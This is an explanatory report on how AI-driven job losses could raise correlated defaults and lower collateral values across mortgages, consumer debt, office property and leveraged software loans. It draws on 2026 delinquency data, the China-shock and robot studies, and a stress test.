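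The Basel Committee's rules fix the correlation at 0.15 for home mortgages and 0.04 for credit cards. Banks that use the formula hold capital to cover the gap between bad-year and average losses, and raising the correlation from 0.15 to 0.30 roughly doubles that gap. But because the correlation is fixed, required capital would not rise if AI made borrowers' defaults more correlated.

The model also has only one common factor, so it can't distinguish a slump in construction from one in office work. It relies on the normal distribution, which tends to understate how often extreme events occur together.

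### Borrowers with excellent credit scores

US mortgage lenders have become much choosier since the housing bubble of the 2000s. McBride (2026) notes in *Q3 NY Fed Report* that a large majority of recent mortgages went to borrowers with credit scores above 760, and almost none to those below 620. This protects well against a repeat of 2007. But a credit score is based on how someone has handled debt, so it is a poor guide to whether their occupation will still pay well in five years.

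Chen says the danger comes from loans that were sound when the bank made them. The borrowers had credit scores of 780 or more and made 20% down payments, but technology later undermined the income that they and the bank had taken for granted.

AI could well make such borrowers default together. An AI agent that learns to handle insurance claims can replace claims handlers in many cities at once. Couples who both do office work may not have a second salary to fall back on when one of them is laid off. If the layoffs don't come until a recession, as in the research on routine jobs that Gopinath cited, they could happen within a year or so of each other.

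The Basel rules already make a similar assumption for company loans and some consumer loans, assigning safer borrowers a higher correlation. The reasoning is that safer borrowers usually default only when the whole economy is in trouble, while riskier ones can default for many private reasons. For mortgages, the rules use the same correlation for every borrower. In a group with an average default rate of 0.5%, raising the correlation from 0.15 to 0.30 raises the bad-year default rate from about 7% to about 15%.

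But employers will adopt AI at different speeds, and the formula covers a single year. If the same number of defaults were spread over five years, banks could cover many of the losses from annual profits. Borrowers with excellent credit scores also tend to have more savings, which would stagger their defaults further. AI would probably raise the correlation among these borrowers' defaults, but nobody has measured by how much.

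Chen argues that a rise in individual defaults would become a crisis in the whole mortgage market only if the income losses last, they hit similar borrowers together, and those borrowers cannot refinance or renegotiate their loans. AI could bring about the first two conditions, but the third depends on interest rates and the housing market.

Chen also proposes testing the prediction on borrowers with credit scores of 780 or more in technology centers such as San Francisco, Seattle, Austin and New York. The prediction fails if their rate of serious delinquency (payments at least 90 days late) stays at or below the national average. In state-level data for borrowers of all scores, McBride finds that no state really stands out now. In the housing bust, Nevada, California, Florida and Arizona had the most homeowners in serious delinquency.

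### Credit cards, car loans and student loans

Displaced workers may fall behind on other debts before they miss a mortgage payment. The New York Fed (2026) published the figures in the table in August. They show the share of each type of debt that became seriously delinquent over the previous year.

| Type of loan | Amount owed | Year to mid-2025 | Year to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $13.1 trillion | 1.29% | 1.52% |
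| Home equity lines of credit | $0.46 trillion | 1.15% | 1.15% |
| Car loans | $1.7 trillion | 2.93% | 3.00% |
| Credit cards | $1.26 trillion | 6.93% | 6.97% |
| Student loans | $1.65 trillion | 12.88% | 7.83% |

Credit card debt has no collateral, so losses can be large even though balances are small. At these rates, about $200 billion of mortgages and $88 billion of card debt become seriously delinquent in a year. If all of it defaulted, and lenders lost an assumed 6.25% of the mortgage debt and 80% of the card debt, they would lose about $12 billion on mortgages and $70 billion on cards. Card issuers charge high interest rates to cover losses like these, but a sudden surge in defaults could cause larger losses than they had planned for.

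Car loans have collateral, but a car loses value quickly and the borrower can drive it away. Most student debt is owed to the federal government, so defaults on it cost taxpayers more than they cost banks. But student loan payments still leave borrowers whose income has fallen with less money for the mortgage.

A laid-off homeowner can also stay current on the mortgage for months by using credit cards or a home equity line of credit, which lets owners borrow against their houses. The New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026) shows that total card limits grew by $85 billion in one quarter and that balances on home equity lines rose for the 17th quarter in a row. If the homeowner doesn't find a new job, the household defaults with more debt and less equity than it had at the time of the layoff, and the mortgage lender sees the warning signs late.

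### Who is falling behind now

In the third quarter of 2026, 5% of US household debt was overdue, up from 4.7% in the second. This was similar to the share before the pandemic and far below the share during the financial crisis (Derby, 2026, *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*).

Mortgage delinquencies have been rising slowly. The share of home loans with late payments was 4.42%, up 0.43 percentage points in a year, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association (McBride, 2026). Loans that were at least 90 days late or in foreclosure had increased for five quarters in a row. The foreclosure rate on loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serves many buyers with small down payments, reached 1.89%, the highest since early 2017.

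Late payments have also risen slightly on better-protected loans. Among loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two big government-sponsored mortgage companies, the share that were 30 to 59 days late rose by 0.13 percentage points in the second quarter, according to Finkelstein (2026), in *Conforming short-term delinquencies spike in second quarter*. Most borrowers who are a month or so behind catch up, so this is weak evidence of trouble.

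The gap between neighborhoods is much larger. In the poorest areas, 10.3% of credit card balances became seriously delinquent over the past year, compared with 4.4% in the richest, according to *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living* (Bragg, 2026). The 90-day mortgage delinquency rate in the lowest-income ZIP codes rose from 0.5% in 2021 to 3% by the end of 2025, while rates in richer neighborhoods remained historically low (Axios, 2026).

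This pattern is nearly the opposite of what Citrini and Chen fear, since their scenarios start with high earners. *A Look at the Wider Divide in Credit Card Delinquency by Income* (Lee, Mangrum and colleagues, 2026) links the credit card gap partly to looser lending during the pandemic. AI is not needed to explain the gap. Still, the savings of well-paid workers could hide the early stages of a displacement shock.

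Local unemployment still seems to matter more for mortgage delinquency than local house prices do. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, found that delinquency rose where unemployment rose and where house prices fell, but that the link with unemployment was stronger. By early 2026, unemployment had risen in two-thirds of US counties, according to the New York Fed, as quoted in Davis Vanguard's *Financial Stress Deepens for Lower-Income Families as Mortgage Rates Rise* (2026).

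But local averages can hide what happens to individual households. Gerardi and colleagues noted that earlier studies had found job loss to be a weak predictor of default because they used regional unemployment rates. In household-level data, families with an unemployed head were about three times as likely to default as others.

An AI shock would be hard to detect for the same reason. The New York Fed's quarterly report breaks down delinquency by loan type, age and state, but not by credit score or occupation. Credit reports generally don't record income, so researchers use the average income in a borrower's ZIP code. If accountants with excellent scores began missing payments, the national figures would barely move. Mortgage lenders ask applicants about their jobs, so they could look for this pattern in their own files.

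### What has stopped defaults before

Unemployment insurance has a strong record of preventing defaults. In *Unemployment Insurance as a Housing Market Stabilizer* (2018), Joanne Hsu, David Matsa and Brian Melzer compared US states whose benefits differed in generosity and changed at different times. They found that more generous benefits helped unemployed people avoid default, and estimated that the expansion of benefits during the Great Recession prevented more than 1.3 million foreclosures. Their results suggest that help with payments can prevent foreclosure even when borrowers owe far more than their homes are worth, which fits Ganong and Noel's finding that lost income is the main cause of default.

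Unemployment benefits would do less to keep a well-paid professional from defaulting. If a household that used to earn $8,000 a month receives $2,000 in benefits, a $2,000 mortgage payment uses all of it, and the household has to cover everything else from savings or other sources. In a long slump, the benefits would also run out unless Congress extended them, as it did after 2008.

In 2020, Congress required many mortgage lenders to let borrowers postpone payments, and the government paused payments on most student loans. These measures gave people time to return to work, and many did within months because their old jobs still existed.

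The pauses also raised some borrowers' credit scores while their finances were fragile, because missed payments didn't count as late. EconoTimes' *New York Fed links wider credit card distress gap to pandemic lending* (2026) reports that the median score of people receiving new credit cards fell from 699 in 2017–19 to 688 in 2020–22. Because scores in general were rising, this drop understated how far lenders had loosened their standards. The cards issued in 2020–22 accounted for much of the new serious delinquency in 2023. Student borrowers are still struggling with the return to payments, and in the third quarter of 2026, 10.9% of student debt was more than 90 days late.

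A payment pause helps much less if the lost income never comes back. If a household owes $320,000 on a $400,000 house at 6% interest, a year without payments adds about $19,000 in unpaid interest and raises its loan-to-value ratio from 80% to 85%. A borrower who is back at the old salary can manage that, but one whose new job pays a third less still can't afford the payments and now owes more. The pause does give that borrower time to retrain or to sell the house without rushing.

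A permanent loss of income calls for a permanent change to the loan. If the household has 25 years left to pay, its monthly payment is $2,062. Stretching the loan to 40 years cuts the payment by 15%, to $1,761, and the lender is eventually repaid with full interest. If the lender also lowers the interest rate to 4%, the payment falls to $1,337, 35% below the original. That would be enough for many people who had taken a lower-paid job, but not for Citrini's product manager, whose income fell by three-quarters.

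The lender compares the value of the 4% loan with what it would recover through foreclosure. Discounted at the original 6% rate, the loan's payments are worth about $243,000. If foreclosure recovers 75% of the house's value, the lender would get $300,000 at the original price, so it has little reason to offer the 4% loan. If the house loses a fifth of its value, foreclosure would bring in only $240,000, and the 4% loan becomes slightly better for the lender, provided the borrower doesn't default again.

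## How job losses could lower the value of homes and offices

How much value a house loses after mass layoffs depends largely on who can still afford to buy it. Only a few percent of a city's homes sell in a typical year, and their prices determine the estimated value of the rest. When layoffs leave a city short of buyers, the few homes that sell go for less, and appraisers then lower their estimates for nearby homes, including those of people whose jobs are safe.

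Other effects take longer to lower prices. Some of the unemployed leave, and people who would have moved to the city for work go elsewhere. Owners who can't make their mortgage payments sell or lose their homes, which adds to the supply when there are already too few buyers. Tax revenue falls along with home values and shop sales, and if the local government responds by cutting services, fewer families want to live in the city.

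### What Chinese imports did to American house prices

The best measurements of this process come from studies of competition with Chinese factories, which hit some parts of the United States hard from the 1990s but left others almost untouched. In *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, Feler and Senses compared 722 commuting zones (groups of counties in which people both live and work) between 1990 and 2007. Strong US demand could have raised both imports and incomes, so they predicted each area's exposure from what China sold to other rich countries. The table shows how an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker affected an area over ten years, compared with less exposed areas.

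| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Average household income | 1.5% lower |
| Median home value | 5.4% lower |
| Median rent | 2.5% lower |
| Revenue that local governments raise themselves, per person | 2.9% lower |
| Local spending on public welfare, per person | 7.7% lower |
| Local spending on education, per person | 0.9% lower |
| Property crime | 3.5% higher |

Home values fell by about twice as much as rents. Rent reflects the current value of living in a home, while the price also reflects the value buyers expect it to have later, so buyers may have expected the decline to last.

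These results show home values in exposed areas falling behind those elsewhere, which is a milder problem for lenders than falling prices. The median home value across all areas rose by about 65% after inflation over the period, and between 2000 and 2007 values rose even in the most exposed quarter of areas. A house that gains less than houses elsewhere still covers its mortgage. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022) found the results generally robust in *A Replication of “Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods”*.

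Feler and Senses also estimated that a 1% fall in household income lowers property values by 3.7%. At that rate, an income loss of only 8% could lower house prices by 30%, but this extrapolates well beyond the data, in which the typical income loss was around 1.5%. The study period also ended near the top of a housing boom, when prices in less affected places were rising unusually fast. In addition, the method attributes the entire effect of imports on house prices to lost income, including the effect of people's fear that more factories would close.

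The tax channel was fairly weak. Property taxes make up around 80% of local tax revenue, and state and federal transfers didn't, on average, replace the lost revenue. But officials can raise tax rates when property values fall, and earlier research that Feler and Senses cite suggests that they offset about 60% of price changes this way. Student-teacher ratios worsened slightly. Families may eventually avoid a city for such reasons, though this would take years to affect prices much.

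### Falling house prices also cost jobs

When house prices fall, owners feel poorer and spend less, and builders build less. Xu, Ma and Feenstra's 2019 working paper, *Magnification of the ‘China Shock’ Through the U.S. Housing Market*, estimated that 20–25% of the effect of Chinese imports on manufacturing jobs came through housing. The version published in 2023 raised the estimate to 26–31%. The working paper found that housing played an even clearer role in construction. An extra $1,000 of imports per worker reduced construction employment by 3.4%, but imports had no significant separate effect once the model accounted for house values.

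This work builds on a method from Autor, Dorn and Hanson, who had rejected an earlier form of its argument. In *Response to Robert Feenstra, Hong Ma, and Yuan Xu's Comment*, they objected that the earlier version had inadvertently used the import shock to predict house prices, and so had blamed housing for job losses that imports caused. The later work goes some way toward answering them, because it predicts house prices partly from steep slopes, wetlands and other features that limit building.

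In Xu and colleagues' model, imports explained only about 3–7% of the variation across areas in predicted house-value changes. Limits on building and the sudden price jumps of the boom explained far more. The import shock did so much local damage that economists have studied it for more than a decade, yet its influence on house prices was small compared with that of the housing cycle. An AI displacement shock would have to be much larger, or arrive when prices were already weak, to cause a large fall in prices on its own.

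### Which homes, and which cities

In *Location, Location, Location*, Jaimovich, Terry and Vincent (2020) used data on tens of millions of home sales to see which owners fell behind. From 2001 to 2006, prices grew about 3.1 percentage points a year more slowly in an area with a lot of manufacturing than in one with little. The gap was 4.6 points for the cheapest third of homes and 3.0 points for the most expensive third. By 2015 the expensive homes had caught up, but the cheapest still lagged. The authors offer a plausible explanation, that factory workers tend to live in cheaper homes, but they don't claim that manufacturing caused the gap.

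By the same reasoning, AI that replaced accountants and programmers would most reduce the prices of the mid-priced and expensive homes where they live. So far, nearly the opposite has happened in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fortune (2026) reports that home prices there rose by about 20% in every price range from 2020 to 2022, but that money from AI has since raised the prices of luxury homes while prices at the lower end have fallen. Daryl Fairweather, chief economist at the property company Redfin, said that many people had become very rich from AI while salaried office workers worried about being replaced by it. The newly rich can support the prices of mansions, but they probably won't buy the three-bedroom houses that those workers can no longer afford.

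Home prices in single-industry cities have fallen much further than the import studies found. Chen mentions a 40% drop in Detroit, where foreclosures tripled as car manufacturing collapsed in the 2000s, and a 30% drop in Houston after the oil bust of the 1980s, when many savings and loan associations (mortgage lenders that took deposits) failed. Job losses were only part of the cause, since Detroit's worst years overlapped with the national housing crash and Houston had built far too many homes during the oil boom.

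Houston went through another oil bust in the mid-2010s. Anderson and Kogler, of the mortgage analytics company RiskSpan, say house prices fell 5–15% in Houston, Oklahoma City and Calgary, though they give no source for the range. If the range is about right, this bust did much less damage than the earlier one, at a time when Houston had fewer empty houses and borrowers had sounder loans.

A local slump may also not show up in national figures. Average US house prices rose by 1.0% in the year to November 2025, while prices along Florida's Gulf Coast fell sharply, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Where Are Mortgage Delinquencies Rising the Most?* (2026). Chen notes that a regional collapse like Detroit's need not spread to the rest of the country. AI could cause a wider slump because so many cities depend on office work, but only if employers in those cities cut jobs at around the same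 time.

### What robots add to the evidence

Industrial robots are a closer comparison to AI than imports are, because they replace workers in factories that stay open. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found that robots reduced employment and wages in the US areas that used them most. Faber, Sarto and Tabellini (2022), in *Local Shocks and Internal Migration*, found that robots shrank the local population but Chinese imports did not, even though both destroyed factory jobs. Residents mostly stayed, but about four fewer working-age newcomers arrived for each new robot.

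Faber and colleagues traced the difference to jobs outside manufacturing. Robots, unlike imports, also eliminated jobs in retail and business services, and the highly skilled people who might have taken some of those jobs responded more than twice as strongly as other workers. AI would affect these highly skilled people most. A city that lost its office jobs might run short of homebuyers sooner than the factory towns did, because its buyers can choose another city. But if AI replaced the same work everywhere, they would have less reason to choose one city over another.

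This pattern has exceptions. Bekhtiar (2025) found that young and less-skilled people did leave remote rural areas after robots arrived. *The relationship between robotics and housing prices*, by Zhou, Peng and colleagues, found that one more robot per 10,000 workers raised house prices in Chinese cities by about 3%, mainly because the robots attracted skilled migrants. The way Chinese cities raise money from land made the increase larger. A city that builds or runs AI might gain in the same way, at the expense of cities that only use it to cut staff.

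Other studies confirm that households borrow to get through a loss of income. VoxChina's *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* describes research in which Chinese families exposed to robots borrowed 10% more and kept their spending steady. *Import Competition and Household Debt* (Barrot, Loualiche and colleagues, 2022) found that household debt grew faster in parts of the United States with stronger import competition, because owners borrowed against their homes. They did so especially where house prices were rising quickly, and the added debt left their lenders with less protection.

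### How one foreclosure affects the next house

In *Forced Sales and House Prices*, John Campbell, Stefano Giglio and Parag Pathak (2011) studied about twenty years of sales in Massachusetts and found that foreclosed homes sold for 27% less on average than similar homes. The discount probably reflects neglect, the risk of vandalism in an empty house, and the lender's hurry to sell. The researchers also estimated that a foreclosure lowers the price of a house about 80 meters (0.05 miles) away by around 1%.

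One percent is a small loss for a single neighbor, but a foreclosure affects many neighbors, and a street can have several foreclosures. The national effect is hard to measure because falling prices also cause foreclosures. In *Foreclosures, House Prices, and the Real Economy*, Atif Mian, Amir Sufi and Francesco Trebbi (2015) addressed this problem by comparing states that make lenders go to court before they foreclose with states that don't. In states without this requirement, lenders were about twice as likely to foreclose on delinquent owners between 2007 and 2009, and the extra foreclosures caused a large fall in house prices, home building and consumer spending.

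Some evidence suggests that the states with faster foreclosures also recovered more strongly between 2011 and 2013. Forced sales may therefore have made part of the decline happen sooner and pushed prices below where they would eventually have settled. A bank that has to sell when prices are lowest still bears the loss.

### What the lender gets back

Take a home worth 100 with a loan of 80, and suppose that selling it costs 10% of the price. If prices haven't changed, the sale brings in 90, the lender gets its 80, and the borrower keeps 10. If prices have fallen by 30%, the home sells for 70 and costs 7 to sell. The lender recovers 63 and loses 17, or about 21% of the loan. In general, as long as the result is above zero:

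Loss given default = 1 − (0.9 × sale price ÷ loan)

The table gives the share of the loan that the lender loses for three loan sizes on the same home.

| Fall in price | Left after selling costs | Loan of 60 | Loan of 80 | Loan of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 81 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 20% | 72 | 0% | 10% | 24% |
| 30% | 63 | 0% | 21% | 34% |
| 40% | 54 | 10% | 33% | 43% |

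The lender on the 80 loan loses nothing until prices have fallen by about 11%. After that, each further percentage point of decline costs it more than 1% of the loan. The lender on the 60 loan loses nothing until prices have fallen by a third.

These figures assume an ordinary sale. If the lender also had to accept the 27% foreclosure discount, its loss on the 80 loan after a 30% price fall would double to about 42%, and it would lose about 18% even if prices hadn't fallen. A lender therefore loses much less if the owner sells before foreclosure, which is easier while there are still buyers.

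### A stress test on the most exposed cities

In 2026, Anderson and Kogler tested how an AI displacement shock would affect $196 billion of non-QM loans. These mortgages fall outside the federal "qualified mortgage" standard, often because the borrower proves income with bank statements or rents instead of a salary. The test used the national rise in unemployment and fall in house prices from the 2007–09 crisis, but shifted most of the damage to cities with many jobs that AI could affect. Washington, San Francisco, Boston and Seattle, which were hit less hard than Las Vegas or Phoenix in that crisis, did much worse in this scenario.

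| | Baseline | AI stress scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that eventually default | 3.6% | 7.4% |
| Losses as a share of all loans | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| Implied loss on a defaulted loan | 14% | 30% |

The last row is the second divided by the first. Defaults and the loss on each default both doubled, so total losses more than quadrupled. Borrowers' equity made the biggest difference. Losses rose by over 3 percentage points among loans above 80% of the home's value, compared with 0.16 points among loans at or below 40%.

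The scenario doesn't show how likely these losses are, because the size of the shock was an input. Anderson and Kogler also designed it so that the cities with the most exposed jobs suffered most, and their company sells the tools it recommends. Their exposure scores, based on work by the Brookings Institution, a research organization in Washington, include jobs that AI might make more productive. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, gives the same warning about its own city scores. Still, the test is useful for estimating what a known amount of damage would cost if it happened somewhere new. A loss of 2.2% on $196 billion is about $4.3 billion, which would noticeably affect investors in these loans but not the financial system as a whole.

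Job losses from automation have not yet visibly lowered property values. According to Mortgage Professional America's *Why AI could spark a US housing market slowdown*, layoffs linked to AI have barely affected the housing market, and high borrowing costs and high prices matter more. Employers gave AI as the main reason for over 48,000 job cuts in 2025, roughly 0.03% of the US labor force, so a reaction in house prices would have been surprising.

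### Offices could lose value faster than homes

People who lose their jobs still need somewhere to live, but their employers need less office space. An office building's costs also hardly change when tenants leave. Suppose a building collects $10 million a year in rent and spends $4 million on taxes, maintenance and staff. If investors want a 6% return, the remaining $6 million makes it worth $100 million. If a fifth of the space empties and costs stay the same, rent drops by 20% to $8 million and income drops to $4 million, which cuts the building's value by a third, to $67 million. If nervous investors then demand 7%, the value falls to $57 million.

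An owner who had borrowed $60 million at 5% would still earn enough to pay the $3 million of annual interest, but would owe 105% of the building's value when the loan came due. Long leases delay the damage further, because a company that cuts half its staff this year may keep paying rent on empty floors for another five years. Office loans can therefore look healthy well after the jobs have gone.

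Remote work offers evidence of what happens to office values when companies need less space. *Work from Home and the Office Real Estate Apocalypse* (Gupta, Mittal and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that it cut the long-run value of New York City's offices by 46% and destroyed $556.8 billion of value across all US office markets. These estimates include both the lost rent and the higher return that investors demanded. After a 46% fall, a loan that was 60% of a building's value becomes 111% of it. Tenants moved to better buildings, which limited the losses there, while lower-quality buildings risk becoming stranded assets.

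Lenders were still dealing with the results several years later. In October 2025, the data company Trepp reported that more than 11% of office loans in US commercial mortgage-backed securities (bonds that pay investors from a pool of property loans) were delinquent, a record at the time.

The losses in office value from AI and from remote work overlap, so they can't simply be added together. Space that a company gave up in 2022 can't be vacated again, and buildings whose values have already fallen have less left to lose. But AI job losses would be worse in one respect, because they would reduce demand for both offices and homes, whereas remote workers kept their salaries and spent them near home. Gupta and colleagues warn that lower office values also hurt city budgets, so the same local government could lose tax revenue from both offices and homes.

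AI companies also rent offices, and their growth can replace lost tenants in a few places, but it seems unlikely to fill the back offices of Hartford or Des Moines. In 2023, OpenAI took over close to half a million square feet in San Francisco from Uber, enough for about 2,400 people at 200 square feet each. An insurer that cut 10,000 office jobs would empty about four times as much space, probably in another city.

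### What limits the damage, and who pays for the rest

Homeowners' equity is the strongest protection. Anderson and Kogler tested non-QM loans, which are riskier than most. Even so, about half of the balance was on loans below 60% of the home's value, and less than 5% was on loans above 80%. In the mid-2000s, by contrast, many borrowers had put down little or nothing. But averages overstate the equity of the people most at risk. A 35-year-old programmer who bought at last year's prices has far less equity than a retired neighbor and is far more likely to lose a salary to AI.

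Changes in demand affect home prices more where builders can't easily add homes. For this reason, Xu and colleagues expected the import shock to do more damage through housing in those places. A housing shortage keeps prices high, and a city with few empty homes can lose some buyers before sellers have to accept less, but this protection is weaker than it seems. San Francisco and Boston are short of homes and full of office workers, so their prices could fall further if those workers lose their incomes.

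US mortgage losses fall on many parties. The owner's equity absorbs losses first. If the loan was for more than 80% of the home's value, a private insurer usually covers part of the remaining loss. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee payment to the investors who hold them, and they pay other investors to share some of the risk. The Federal Housing Administration insures other loans, and the Department of Veterans Affairs guarantees part of each loan it backs. Together, these companies and agencies back roughly two-thirds of US home mortgage debt. Banks and private investors bear the risk on most of the rest.

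This arrangement protects banks better than it protects taxpayers, who put about $190 billion into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac after the last housing crash. It also excludes the largest mortgages, where an AI displacement shock would do the most harm. In 2026, the two companies could buy loans of up to $832,750 in most of the country and $1,249,125 in the most expensive areas. Larger loans mostly stay with banks or go to private investors, and the borrowers are the well-paid professionals whom Citrini and Chen worry about. Anderson and Kogler found that the cities most exposed to AI are also among the biggest markets for private mortgage securities, which have no government guarantee.

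Office loans have no guarantor like Fannie Mae or the Federal Housing Administration. When an office building's owner can't repay a loan, the loss falls on the bank, insurance company or bond investors holding it. A small bank that has lent against a few large buildings may have to bear the whole loss itself.

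## How AI could strand business assets and the loans behind them

Many companies borrow mainly against the profits they expect to earn in later years, and AI could shorten the time those profits last. If the profits end early, the lender may have little else to sell, unlike a lender on an empty office building, who can still sell the land and building. Years before the borrower misses a payment, such a loan can become worth less than the amount owed.

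### What a shorter life does to a loan

Suppose a software product earns $10 million a year. A buyer would pay less than $10 million for each future year of earnings, because money that arrives later is worth less than money now. The usual formula is:

Value today = yearly earnings × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) ÷ r

Here r is the discount rate (the yearly return the buyer requires) and n is the number of years the product keeps earning. The table uses r = 7% and a loan of $60 million.

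| Years of earnings left | Value today | Loan-to-value ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $106 million | 57% |
| 15 | $91 million | 66% |
| 10 | $70 million | 85% |
| 8 | $60 million | 100% |
| 7 | $54 million | 111% |
| 5 | $41 million | 146% |

If AI cuts the product's remaining life from 20 years to seven, the product loses about half its value and is worth less than the loan. But it earns as much this year as last year. Interest at 7% comes to $4.2 million, and earnings cover debt service about 2.4 times, so the borrower still looks healthy in the lender's records. Lenders to coal mines and oil fields face a similar problem.

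The eventual loss depends heavily on how soon the lender notices. If the lender collects the full $10 million every year, the borrower owes only about $10 million when the earnings stop at the end of the seventh year. If the borrower pays the lender only interest and pays its owners the other $5.8 million each year, it still owes $60 million at that point and has nothing left to repay it with.

Earnings usually fade instead of stopping on a set date. If they start at $10 million and shrink by 15% a year, the product is worth about $45 million, less than in the seven-year case. But a lender would at least see the decline in the accounts. AI could also raise earnings while they last by making the product cheaper to maintain. Seven years at $15 million are worth $81 million, easily enough to cover the loan.

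### Companies whose customers could use AI instead

Software companies could lose customers who build their own tools with AI, or who have an AI agent do the work that employees did with the software. Customers who stay could also pay less, because many software companies charge per user. An insurer that cuts half its claims staff, for example, needs half as many licenses for its claims software.

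An outsourcing company that answers calls or keeps accounts for clients is more directly exposed, since it sells labor that AI may replace. However, most of its costs are wages, which it can cut when it loses a contract. It may even keep the contract by using AI itself and charging less. Consulting firms also sell people's time, but they are often owned by their partners and many have little debt, so AI could badly damage their business without causing large losses for lenders.

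The debt is much larger in software because private equity firms buy software companies largely with borrowed money, which the companies themselves must then repay. Lenders lent a lot against subscriptions because they looked like dependable income. The table shows debt service cover, counting interest only, for an invented company with $100 million of revenue, $70 million of costs and $180 million of debt.

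| | Interest at 9% | Interest at 13% |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue holds steady | 1.85 | 1.28 |
| Revenue falls by 10%, costs stay the same | 1.23 | 0.85 |

The company can survive either a modest loss of customers or a much higher interest rate, but not both. Lenders' fear of AI could therefore do some of the damage by itself, because it raises the rate the company pays when it refinances its loan.

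### Why there is little to sell after a default

If a trucking company defaults, its lender can sell the trucks to another trucking company. A software company's lender can take the code, the brand and the customer contracts, but these are valuable only if customers keep paying. During a bankruptcy, the best engineers tend to leave and customers start looking for a supplier they expect to stay in business.

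Some lenders set the size of a loan as a multiple of yearly subscription revenue. For example, a company with $50 million of this revenue might borrow twice that, or $100 million, when it could be sold for five times its revenue, or $250 million. The loan-to-value ratio is a comfortable 40%. If AI then reduces revenue to $40 million and buyers will pay only one and a half times revenue, the company is worth $60 million and the lender loses 40% of its loan. The price falls by about three-quarters when revenue falls by only a fifth, because buyers no longer expect the remaining revenue to last.

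When a software company is stranded, the same event that makes it default also destroys the lender's collateral. With a mortgage, a borrower can default while the house holds its value, as when someone loses a job in a city where prices are rising.

### Software loans in 2026

Investors began to demand higher yields for this risk in 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Software Loan Yields Rise Above 13% as $65 Billion Maturity Wall* (2026), yields on software loans rose from around 9% early in the year to more than 13% in November. The gap between these yields and those on leveraged loans overall (loans to companies that already have a lot of debt) grew from about one percentage point to more than three. About $65 billion of software debt comes due in 2028 and 2029, and borrowers rated B- or lower, at least six steps below investment grade, owe $45 billion of it.

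If a lender recovers 40% of a software loan after default, three extra points of yield would cover the losses from about five more defaults a year per hundred loans. Investors probably expect fewer than that, since part of the extra yield compensates them for uncertainty.

Those defaults have not happened so far. The rating agency Fitch tracks about 1,300 borrowers in US private credit, where companies borrow from investment funds instead of banks or the public bond market. Their twelve-month default rate reached a record 6.3% in August 2026, according to 杨's *美国私募信贷违约率升至6.3%，再创新高，软件行业违约率却降至0.6%* (in Chinese). The rate was 9.9% in both health care and manufacturing, but in software it fell from 1.2% to 0.6%, the lowest of any industry.

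That 0.6% supports only limited conclusions. If a fifth of the 1,300 borrowers are software companies, it amounts to one or two defaults. A company whose product AI will replace in 2030 also has no reason to default in 2026, particularly if its loan isn't due for two more years. But the figure does rule out AI as the cause of the record default rate. Fitch blamed uncertainty about interest rates and inflation, which made it hard for private equity owners to sell struggling companies before their loans came due.

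The record also depends on what Fitch counts as a default. Of the 89 defaults over the year, 47% involved borrowers that put off interest or paid it by adding to their debt, and in August the most common type was an extension of a distressed borrower's repayment date. These arrangements may save a company that needs time. But when a company's product is stranded, they reduce what the lender collects in the years when the company still has cash, which is the opposite of what the earlier example calls for.

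The investment bank Houlihan Lokey found that defaults in its own data nearly doubled in the third quarter. Noto (2026) reports in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* that most of the increase came from broken covenants rather than missed payments. A covenant is a promise in the loan contract, such as to keep debt below a set multiple of earnings. When a company breaks one, the lender can demand more collateral or stop payouts to the owners while the company still has money, so such defaults can be a sign that lenders are protecting themselves in time.

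Funds are also making fewer loans to software companies owned by private equity, with a few exceptions, according to Vukelj's *Private Credit* (2026). That limits future losses but makes refinancing harder for companies that borrowed when credit was easier to get.

### Private credit funds and the banks behind them

Tony Yoseloff, chief investment officer of the hedge fund firm Davidson Kempner, said in November that about a third of US private credit loans in recent years had gone to software. He saw more trouble in private credit than in public markets, and blamed interest rates and high purchase prices as well as software itself, according to 金融界's *“AI颠覆一切”撞上再融资压力! 多家对冲基金警告* (2026). Hedge funds can profit from falling prices, but published accounts support part of his point. 龙, in *私募信贷风险暗涌*, relays a Wall Street Journal analysis from August of funds run by Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl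 and Golub. Their bad loans were at the highest level since at least 2021, reaching 2.8% at a Blue Owl fund. Software made up more than 20% of many portfolios, but the bad loans had so far been mostly in health care and in businesses hurt by oil prices.

If software loans failed as well, the losses would fall on a fund's investors before the banks that lend to it. Suppose a fund has $200 million of loans, financed with $100 million from its investors and $100 million borrowed from banks. A third of the loans are to software companies, all of them default, and the fund recovers 40% of what they owe. The fund loses $40 million, which is 40% of its investors' money, but the banks can still expect to be repaid in full.

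Investors who fear such a loss may try to withdraw their money before others do. Private credit loans are hard to sell, so many funds that are open to individuals cap withdrawals, often at about 5% of the fund each quarter. The cap prevents the kind of hurried sales that could bring down a bank in a run, but it also locks investors in. Several large funds blocked withdrawals in early 2026. In May the Federal Reserve judged the risk from further requests "limited and manageable", according to Gulf Times' *Fed sees private credit redemptions as ‘manageable’ risks*. Six months later, funds were still limiting withdrawals and more money was leaving than coming in, according to the Fed's next review, as reported in *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026).

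Direct bank lending to these funds looks small next to bank capital, at least in Europe. *Stress in global private credit markets and its implications for euro area* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines the links for the European Central Bank. Euro area banks had €62.5 billion of exposure to private credit worldwide, or 2.5% of their equity, according to FStech's *Eurozone not systemically vulnerable to private credit risks, ECB says*. On average, they could lose all of it and remain solvent. The ECB estimated their losses at no more than 1.3% of equity, partly because banks are first in line for repayment, according to Insurance Journal's *Private Credit Losses May Hit Insurers More Than Banks, ECB Says* (2026). Insurers and pension funds could lose more if trouble spread to the prices of other risky loans, bonds and shares.

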